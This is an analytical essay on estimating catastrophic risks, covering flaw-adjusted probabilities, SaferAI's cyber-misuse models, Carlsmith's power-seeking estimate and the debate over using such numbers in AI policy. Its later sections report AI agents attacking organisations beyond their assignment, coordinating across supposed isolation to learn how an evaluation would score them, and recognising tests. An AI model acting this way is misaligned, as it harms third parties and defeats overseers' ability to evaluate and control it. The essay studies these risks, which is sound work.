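An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion has given only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if her argument is sound. Suppose that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a probability of one in 1,000:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the calculated figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the result.

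A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, though some retractions are for misconduct. Physicists also make serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

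Ord and colleagues also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists had considered whether it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter, and an influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps. A one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere, far larger than the estimated risk.

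The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions of the same kind. People could only ever observe that their own planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden a large risk. But the oversight shows that experts can miss a serious gap in an argument about the survival of the planet.

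Extra uncertainty is more likely to raise an estimate of one in a billion than to lower it, because there is almost no room below it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, a forum post, recommends moving back towards one's earlier belief if an argument fails. If an election model makes one candidate almost certain to win, a flaw in the model would bring the forecast back towards 50%. A one-in-a-billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players needs no such correction, because that was already the sensible starting point.

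Ord and colleagues also consider whether their reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They apply the formula to their own paper as well. If there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the calculated risk of one in a billion was right, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

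The best remedy for a possible flaw in one argument is a second argument that does not depend on it. Safety analysts for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. They added that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case natural collisions would already have shown whether they were dangerous. Finally, they argued that if uncharged black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The collider would be dangerous only if all three arguments failed. They are less reassuring if more than one of them relies on the same mistaken physics.

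The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it. In the example, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million would reduce the final answer from one in a million to two in a billion. The formula includes unforeseen scenarios, since an argument can be flawed because it overlooks one, but the analyst still has to guess how likely they are to end in catastrophe.

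The correction is useful mainly when someone claims that a catastrophe is practically impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to courts. It mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A judge should worry far more about an error in the argument than about a risk of that size. The correction makes little difference to moderately high estimates. In an example from Ord and colleagues, it raises a probability from 10% to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The correction would therefore barely change most of the estimates in the previous section, and the dispute about them is over the arguments themselves.

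### Rating the evidence

An analyst can also leave the probability as it is and rate the evidence for it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has separate scales for probability and confidence. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence is graded in five steps, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Authors can give a confidence grade even when they know too little to give a probability.

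Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, recommends reporting the "strength of knowledge" behind each probability. In a scheme he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is rated weak if the assumptions greatly simplify reality, the data are missing or unreliable, experts disagree, or nobody understands the process well enough to model it. The familiar tank and the new one would have the same yearly probability of exploding but different ratings.

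Other assessors rate the certainty of each conclusion or input. For *Welfare of pigs on farm*, EFSA's experts placed their certainty about each conclusion in one of three ranges. Resources' *How certain is that environmental risk estimate* grades the six factors in an environmental risk estimate on a scale from "extreme uncertainty" to "extreme certainty", and acknowledges that the grades are arbitrary. A reader can see which factor is least certain, but there is no accepted way to multiply grades such as "moderate" and "high", so she cannot work out how uncertain the final estimate is.

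A manager can't decide what to do from a rating of the evidence alone. If one hazard has a 1% probability based on strong evidence and another has a 0.5% probability based on weak evidence, she still has to choose which to deal with first. The rating is most useful if she can wait, because the 0.5% estimate is more likely to change after a few months of tests.

A high rating can also be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, based on its temperature and how heat flows through it. He used established physics and measured data, and his estimate would have done well on several of Aven's criteria. But the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. As Ord and colleagues point out, nobody knew at the time that radioactive decay heats the planet.

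Assessors can at least rate how complete their list of hazards is. In *Welfare of sheep and goats at slaughter*, EFSA's panel had little time, so it limited its uncertainty analysis to whether it had listed the right hazards. It warned that missing hazards could lead to an underestimate. Readers learn from this that hazards may be missing, but not which ones or how much harm they could do.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

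Robust decision-making, which RAND researchers developed for cases of deep uncertainty, lets people compare policies without first agreeing on a probability. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures, often thousands, using different models and assumptions. They look for policies that do tolerably well in most futures, find where the leading policy fails, and try to improve that policy.

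A common measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available alternative. Suppose that an explosion would cost $1 billion. The owner of the tank can do nothing, pay $0.5 million a year for a safeguard that should prevent nine explosions in ten, or pay $3 million a year for a replacement that cannot explode. The table gives the expected yearly cost in millions of dollars:

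| Future | Do nothing | Safeguard | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One explosion in 100,000 years | 0.01 | 0.5 | 3 |
| One in 1,000 years | 1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| One in 100 years | 10 | 1.5 | 3 |
| One in 100 years, and the safeguard does not work | 10 | 10.5 | 3 |

In the first three futures, the safeguard costs at most about $0.5 million a year more than the best option. Doing nothing could cost $8.5 million more than the best option, and the replacement about $3 million more. The owner can choose the safeguard without deciding which of the three futures is most likely.

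Including the last row makes the replacement the option with the smallest maximum regret, because the safeguard costs $7.5 million a year more than the replacement if it does not work. The analyst did not have to give this future a probability, but did have to think of it and judge it plausible enough to include. Analysts can therefore justify almost any precaution by adding a sufficiently terrible future, and almost none if they leave it out.

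Kutej and Rass leave robust decision-making and imprecise probabilities out of their main classification because they focus on methods that organisations commonly use in day-to-day risk management, where probabilistic methods still dominate. The methods designed for the most severe uncertainty are therefore less familiar to many of the people who would have to use them.

A robust policy can fail in a future that nobody tested, but some policies depend less than others on a complete list of causes. Keeping houses 500 metres from the tank protects residents from a leak whether the cause is corrosion, sabotage or something nobody has considered. This policy fails if the leak is larger than the planners assumed when they chose the distance.

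## What do quantitative models of AI catastrophe rest on?

Several research teams have tried to model AI catastrophes the way engineers model accidents at chemical plants, by breaking a disaster into steps, estimating each step and combining the results. Most of the numbers in their models come from expert judgment. Cyberattacks have the best data, because criminals have left a record of victims and ransoms, but the most detailed cyber models have yet to be compared with real incidents. There is very little record of biological attacks and none of a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

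### A ransomware gang, step by step

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the economic damage from each as a product:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

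One model concerns gangs of about ten people who break into businesses with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The team began with a baseline, which is the damage such gangs would do without AI:

| Factor | Baseline | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (range 1 to 40) | An assumed 700 "affiliates", who rent ransomware from its developers, narrowed down by a series of percentages |
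| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | A compromise between 150 (staff time), 350 (past successes) and 400 (the income a gang might need) |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | The product of nine steps, judged from security reports |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | Mainly surveys of victims: $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom |

Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year.

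The nine steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They include breaking in (60%), running malicious software (50%), gaining administrator privileges (70%) and spreading to other machines (65%). Each percentage is the chance that a step succeeds if the previous one did, so the team could multiply them.

SaferAI's published reasoning shows how uncertain some of its inputs are. To get from 700 affiliates to ten gangs, the team assumed that 40% of the relevant gangs both steal and encrypt data. Its other sources gave figures from 30% to 96% for similar quantities. Using 90% instead would give about 21 gangs and more than double the estimated damage.

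The number of attempts is even less certain. LockBit, once the largest ransomware service, had about 190 affiliates and 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. The team treated this and similar figures as successes per person, then multiplied by ten for a gang and divided by an assumed success rate of 10% to get 350 attempts. But elsewhere it defines an affiliate as a whole gang. If that is right, the same data give about 35 attempts per gang, and the yearly damage would fall from $102 million to about $18 million. The team gave more weight to its other estimate of 150 attempts, but that depends on its guess about how many days an attack takes.

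Murray and colleagues compared part of their result with an outside figure. They think roughly 3,000 people work as affiliates. If all of these people earned as much as the members of these gangs, their ransoms would total $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms in 2024. This suggests that the estimate of ransom income per gang is not wildly wrong. However, ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled damage, and the figure of 3,000 is itself an assumption.

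### Adding AI to the model

The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. It asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest an AI system could solve, and to estimate, for example, how likely a gang with that system would be to break in. Each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges, covering five tasks for each of ten factors. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA procedure, in which experts make private estimates, discuss them and revise them.

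This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for the ransomware model alone. For the other eight models, SaferAI used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five invented specialists, such as a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. One human expert then looked for implausible answers.

SaferAI ran the models for the best AI systems of October 2025, which newer systems have since overtaken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI system solved 12.5% of those in BountyBench. Claude's estimates for the ransomware gangs rose only slightly from the baseline. The most likely value for the chance of breaking in rose from 60% to 66%, the number of gangs from 10 to 12, and the number of attempts from 200 to 215.

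A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates into a range for the total damage:

| AI system | 5% chance of less than | Most likely | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is not comparable to the $102 million baseline, despite being so close, because it is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the baseline is a product of best guesses.

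The nine human experts estimated that AI would increase the damage much more than Claude estimated, in some cases more than ten times as much. Claude's probabilities were close to theirs, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The humans' mean was also above the middle half of their own distribution, so a few very high values account for much of it. SaferAI gives each expert equal weight, which lets the highest estimates dominate the mean, as they did for the three engineers who disagreed about the storage tank.

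Two of the nine models, those for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, show less damage with 2025 AI than without it. This is partly because Claude predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Claude also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. This drop in the average comes from the estimation method, so it is no reason for a government to worry less about espionage.

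### What SaferAI has checked

SaferAI tested whether its expert reviewers would notice bad numbers. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe altering three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for those three, before sending all 12 to a reviewer, who objected to all three altered ones. This is good evidence that the reviewer was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. The team also found that Claude's estimates generally rose with task difficulty and differed little between benchmarks that measured similar skills. These findings show that the estimates were consistent in these ways, but consistent estimates can still be wrong.

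A better test would be to compare the models with actual losses. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts ten times as much damage but actual yearly losses do not change, its builders should review it. SaferAI had not made such a comparison when it published the models. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and recommend using them only for rough comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first.

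The comparison would be hard to interpret because the models assume that defenders do not respond to AI and that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. If losses stayed flat, the estimates might be wrong or companies might have improved their security. The models also include only the routes to success that SaferAI listed. An analyst can allow for others with a "leak" term, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity.

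When SaferAI presented its method on an online forum, an AI safety researcher asked whether it would be more accurate to ask experts directly about yearly damage. He argued that the model leaves out effects that could change the total enormously. For example, profitable attacks attract more criminals, heavy losses make companies invest in defence, and governments may intervene. An expert who estimates the total can account for these effects. He also thought that agreement on the steps could be misleading. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the formula, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the formula themselves.

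SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that some older research favours breaking a problem down. Two experts who give different totals may also be imagining different attacks, and a detailed model shows where they disagree. But SaferAI conceded that it had not compared the two methods, and agreed that the fixed structure of its models was probably their biggest weakness. It hopes to use both methods in future, which would be worthwhile because a large gap between an expert's total and the product of her probabilities for each step would show that one of them leaves something out.

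SaferAI defends publishing such rough figures by comparing AI today with nuclear power before the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. SaferAI argues that although the study's numbers were poor, it made engineers write down their assumptions, drew attention to neglected accidents and prepared the way for numerical safety limits. The ransomware model already provides the first benefit, because readers can question the 40% and the 350, which they couldn't do if SaferAI had written only that the risk was "significant".

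Numerical limits require accuracy as well as openness. American regulators use a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, which is useful only if analysts can tell a reactor that meets it from one that misses it by a wide margin. Reactor analysts can study the same pumps and valves for decades, but AI developers replace their systems within months, and AI analysts must also account for criminals who look for ways around safety systems. Jackson and colleagues also point out that traditional methods assume analysts can specify most failures in advance, which is a poor fit for AI systems that people use for almost anything.

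### Bands instead of exact figures

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the nuclear industry's method to AI in 2025, using broad bands instead of precise probabilities. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, their framework starts from the AI system rather than a list of familiar attacks. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each could lead to harm, and work backwards from each harm to what would make it possible. They consider harm from incompetence as well as from skill.

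For the likelihood of a scenario, the framework suggests this formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors choose one band for likelihood and another for severity, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic. A matrix then combines the two into one of ten risk levels. Each band can span a factor of ten or more, so assessors don't have to justify choosing 2% over 3%.

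Wide bands do not remove the uncertainty, however. Suppose an assessor is confident only that one of the three probabilities lies between 10% and 100%, and that the other two each lie between 1% and 10%. Their product could be anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100. If the final band covers only a factor of ten, the assessor has to choose between three bands without any failure records to help. The framework's main advantage is its systematic search for hazards, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming.

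### Networks for setting thresholds

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with a proposal to set risk thresholds using a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which events affect which others, together with the probability of each event given its causes. SaferAI also uses one for its calculations. Analysts can enter a new test result and update every probability that depends on it.

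An example with invented figures shows how this could inform a threshold. Experts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system can attack a power grid. They put the yearly risk of a major blackout at 5% if it can and 0.1% if it can't, which gives an overall risk of about 1.1%. The system then passes a test that a capable system would pass 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. This result raises the chance that it is capable to 69% and the yearly risk to about 3.5%. If the regulator's limit is 2%, passing the test should trigger stronger safeguards.

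The arithmetic is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the 5%, which no test of the AI system can provide. Larger networks need many more such numbers. If an event has ten possible causes, each present or absent, they can combine in 1,024 ways, and experts might have to estimate the event's probability for every combination. SaferAI avoided this by making each step of an attack depend only on the previous step and a benchmark score. Analysts therefore have to choose between a simple network that leaves out important connections and a complicated one whose probabilities nobody can estimate reliably.

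### Writing the disaster first

All of these methods require somebody to have thought of the disaster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning if the list of possible events is very incomplete.

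Under one proposal, a team would write detailed stories of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups would work independently, which should help stop a vivid story from getting a high probability just because its author finds it convincing. They would repeat the process regularly, and decision-makers would receive a summary.

In the model, which comes from insurance, disasters occur at random with some average frequency, and each causes a random loss. Carpenter and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their process gives better estimates than relying on observed disasters alone. This is a weak test for AI, because an estimate based only on past catastrophes would be zero.

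Their precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 it asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, spreading radioactive caesium on a wind of five to ten miles per hour. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. They could take the explosion as given, so the example shows that insurers can estimate the losses from an imagined disaster, but not that they can estimate its probability. Detail helps with estimating losses but can make it harder to judge probability, because each added detail makes a story more believable but less probable. Underwriters would therefore have to estimate the probability of a whole class of similar disasters.

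### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation for loss of control is much simpler. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan strategically | 65% |
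| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Building systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

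Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. He based them on his own assessment of the arguments, not on any record of similar events, and later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Other researchers who reviewed the report gave overall estimates from far below 1% to above 75%. A reader who now considers the first two steps certain and accepts his other four numbers gets about 10%.

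Critics object that multiplying many steps makes the answer too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". When people estimate the fifth step, they should assume the first four have already happened, but many fail to adjust enough. They are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If each of six steps really has a 90% chance, the chance of all six is 53%, but someone who estimates 70% for each gets 12%. The list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same disaster.

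The same bias can work in the opposite direction. A pessimist might list six things that must go right for humanity to keep control and give each a 70% chance, which makes the chance of safety 12% and the chance of disaster 88%. Neither calculation breaks any rule of probability, so the choice of what to divide into steps can matter more than the evidence. The method is still useful, because someone who gives a single overall figure can just as easily forget a necessary step. An estimator can check for the bias by calculating the chance of disaster from the steps that lead to it, and the chance of safety from the steps that lead to that. If the two don't add up to about 100%, the estimator should trust neither.

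SaferAI's ransomware model also multiplies many steps, but analysts can compare its total with recorded ransoms and losses. No such figures exist for Carlsmith's.

### From a test score to real harm

Developers can measure what an AI system does in a test much more easily than what criminals would do with it. SaferAI had no benchmark for persuading a company to pay a ransom, so experts had to estimate this from puzzles that partly involved cryptography, and many found it hard to generalise from them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark is likely to help much in estimating the size of ransoms. Claude, answering as each of the five invented specialists, also gave different views on whether the main obstacle for new gangs is technical skill, which AI can supply, or money, organisation and criminal contacts, which it mostly can't.

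Researchers could measure AI's effect more directly by giving some people access to an AI system and comparing their success with that of people without it. Murray and colleagues note that such studies are expensive and apply only to the system tested, so they go out of date quickly. On Cybench, the success rate rose from 12.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. HSE can still use failure rates for chlorine tanks that its staff worked out in the 1980s, but a failure rate for an AI system may be obsolete within a year because people have stopped using that system.

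Unlike a relief valve, which responds the same way to a test as to a real pressure surge, an AI system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model sometimes said it seemed to be in a test. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a harmful action would normally show that the rate of harmful actions is probably below one in 1,000, but that conclusion holds only for situations the system treats in the same way as the tests. Running 30,000 tests would not solve the problem if the system recognised them all as tests.

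This weakness affects misuse and loss of control differently. For misuse, the main concern is that a system might hide an ability, and testers can give it better tools or retrain it to see whether it improves. For loss of control, testers need to know what a system would do given a real opportunity to escape oversight, which they cannot safely provide.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, evidence about AI systems acting without permission came mostly from laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation would score them.

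That is 58% of the agents, but it doesn't mean that an agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack, because the agents were in contact and their decisions were not independent. An estimate of how often such attacks begin should count this as one event, not 700. It also requires a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong, and the published accounts don't give a clear one. That count matters because one attack in 100 runs would be far more worrying than one in a million.

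Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in the same month. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company's models had broken into three real organisations because it had set up the tests incorrectly. People had asked these systems to hack something, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often an AI system doing office work would break into another company.

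The UK's AI Security Institute has produced figures with a known denominator, the number of simulated test runs. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). But the testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and the large difference between the two models suggests that neither figure would reliably predict the next model's rate.

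The incidents should change the mind of anyone who thought unauthorised actions by AI agents were practically impossible. In Carlsmith's terms, the incidents provide some evidence about whether deployed systems will act against people's intentions, but almost none about whether such actions would cause $1 trillion in damage or become impossible to stop.

### Two tests for three kinds of risk

Estimates for cyber misuse, biological misuse and loss of control differ in whether they rest on a validated model and have adequate input data.

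Models of biological misuse rest only partly on quantities that can be measured. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that starts with how many more science and engineering students could make a virus as complex as influenza with AI's help, for example an extra 10%. Righetti and Halstead then ask how much more likely a lone attacker would be to cause an epidemic. If the 10% applied to a million people, 100,000 more could make the virus. There would be one attempt a century if one in ten million of them tried each year, and ten a year if one in 10,000 did. A laboratory study could measure the 10%, but not how many people would want to try.

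Researchers have measured other parts of the problem. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans, but the models of that time were much weaker than today's, and the exercise tested planning, not the ability to build a weapon. No biological attack has killed thousands of people in the past 50 years. By the 3/n rule, the rate was therefore probably below about 6% a year, but this is a loose upper limit, and AI could change the rate.

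| Risk | Is there a validated model? | Are the input data adequate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Not yet. The steps come from real attacks, but SaferAI has not compared its totals with losses | Partly. Ransoms and recovery costs are on record, but failed attacks seldom are, and AI's effect comes from judgment | Fails the first test and partly passes the second, for familiar crimes only |
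| Biological misuse | No. Researchers can test separate parts, such as help with laboratory work, but not the whole route to an epidemic | No. There have been very few attacks, and nobody knows how many people would try | Fails both, though better data on some parts are possible |
| Loss of control | No. Experts disagree about the steps themselves, and systems may behave differently in tests | No. There are some counts of unauthorised actions, but none of how often they become irreversible | Fails both |

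Cyber misuse could pass both tests in time, at least for common crimes such as ransomware. These crimes happen often enough for analysts to make a prediction, wait a year and compare it with the result. A cyberattack that disabled a country's power supply would be much harder to assess, because it would be rare and unlike the crimes in the data.

SaferAI estimates AI's effect on cybercrime against a baseline of cybercrime without AI, but there is no equivalent baseline for loss of control over AI systems. Murray and colleagues intended their method to cover loss of control as well, but SaferAI has since said it is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk.

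### What the workshop left open

A September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues describes a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper lists unresolved questions about how to build models, how many scenarios to cover, how to combine evidence, how to validate and update the results, and who should be responsible.

Jackson and colleagues distinguish questions that need more data from those that involve disagreement about concepts or a lack of suitable institutions. The distinction is useful because these problems need different remedies. Better reporting of failed cyberattacks would improve SaferAI's baseline, for example, but it would not resolve a disagreement between experts about whether an AI system could ever seek power.

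Some of the technical problems also depend on who has access to the evidence. An AI developer knows how many times its agents have run and how often they exceeded their instructions, but it has a commercial interest in a reassuring estimate. Outside analysts may be more impartial but usually lack those records. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend independent evaluation, different levels of disclosure for different audiences, and institutions to keep the models up to date as AI changes.

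## Should the process industry's standard govern estimates of AI risk?

The case for holding AI estimates to an engineering standard has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government should use a number to justify a policy only if the number comes from a validated model or adequate data.
2. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither.
3. So governments should not use them, and nobody should offer them for that purpose.

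The second premise is largely true, since only estimates for familiar cybercrimes come close to having either. Most of the dispute is about the first premise. The process industry has no such rule, because engineers mainly skip a calculation when they can decide without it, so anyone who wants to apply one to AI has to argue for it.

### Three ways to justify a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this standard in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing AI models openly must be able to explain its risk estimate to the people the ban would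 hurt. They don't object to academic forecasts, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI. One way is to count past cases. Car insurers count accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they include. For AI, people have proposed counting extinct species, past upheavals such as the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

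A forecaster can also reason from theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. They extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and use physics and nuclear test data to work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Miller objects to extrapolating in this way from small leaks to large ones, because large leaks have different causes. His objection doesn't apply to asteroids, because large ones hit the Earth for the same reason as small ones. But AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and nobody has a tested theory of either.

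That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists gave extinction at least a 12% chance, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave it less than 0.12%. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation about what a powerful AI might do, without quantitative models.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of overestimating rare events, so even a good record may not be a reason to trust an estimate she cannot explain. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, showing which forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion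 under another.

This conclusion is too strong, because it depends on the mix of questions. In the example, only one event in 100 has a true probability below 1%. A test of only rare events would reveal overestimates much sooner. If a forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happened, her estimates would look too high, because there would be only about a 5% chance of that if they were right. But her skill at forecasting those events might not carry over to AI.

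Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates might be too high, such as the kind of people who choose to work on AI safety. They deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. Someone who thinks AI developers should have to show that their products are safe would count the same weak evidence against the developers.

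### Plausible, but how probable?

Miller's distinction between plausible and probable accidents leads to a similar conclusion. He argues that a metallurgist can judge whether a fatigue crack is plausible in a certain part, but needs failure data to judge how probable it is. In the same way, an AI researcher might be able to explain how a system could come to resist being switched off without being able to say whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

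Miller accepts predictions in business, investment and research planning, but demands a higher standard when a company has to defend its decisions legally. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he objects mainly to how people use the numbers.

His claim about expertise is too general, since superforecasters have given good probabilities for one-off political events. We don't know whether anyone can do the same for AI catastrophe. Judging only plausibility doesn't settle much either, since experts disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all. Even if they agreed that 20 different disasters were plausible, a government that could afford to guard against three would still have to choose which three.

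### Replies that defend numbers

A regulator who refuses to give a probability still has to decide what to do, and her decision implies some view of the odds. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) uses this argument to defend numerical estimates. Someone who takes the New York subway to work tomorrow evidently thinks a terrorist attack on it that day is unlikely, even if she insists that nobody can put a probability on one. The economist Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

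Philosophers have a stricter version called the Dutch book argument. Suppose an official will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2050, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever happens, so she loses 20 cents. If she will buy or sell at the prices she names, she can avoid a certain loss only if the two prices add up to exactly $1, just as the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

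But she can refuse to trade. She might buy the first ticket for 5 cents or less, sell it for 30 cents or more, and turn down anything in between. Nobody can make a certain profit from her, and her prices reveal a range instead of a single probability. Phillips-Robins replies that an official can decline a bet but not a decision, because doing nothing about a risk is also a choice. This is true, but one decision may reveal even less than a bet. If a safeguard is worth buying only when the yearly risk is above 0.2%, an official who rejects it has shown at most that she thinks the risk is lower. She might think it is one in 1,000 or one in a billion, or she might have rejected the safeguard because she had run out of money.

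An implied probability can also be worthless. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notes that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. He cites the social theorist Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in 3000, but who doubted that anybody would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that people should respond to bad estimates by making better ones, and that the intuitions behind precaution are just as prone to bias.

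The argument shows that an official who withholds her number is hiding a judgment, which nobody can then question. But Narayanan and Kapoor demand that the judgment be good enough to justify a policy to the people it would burden, and the argument doesn't establish that.

They make such judgments themselves when they claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus notes this claim and asks how much the risk would increase. The claim depends on comparing two risks that, by their own account, no one can estimate reliably.

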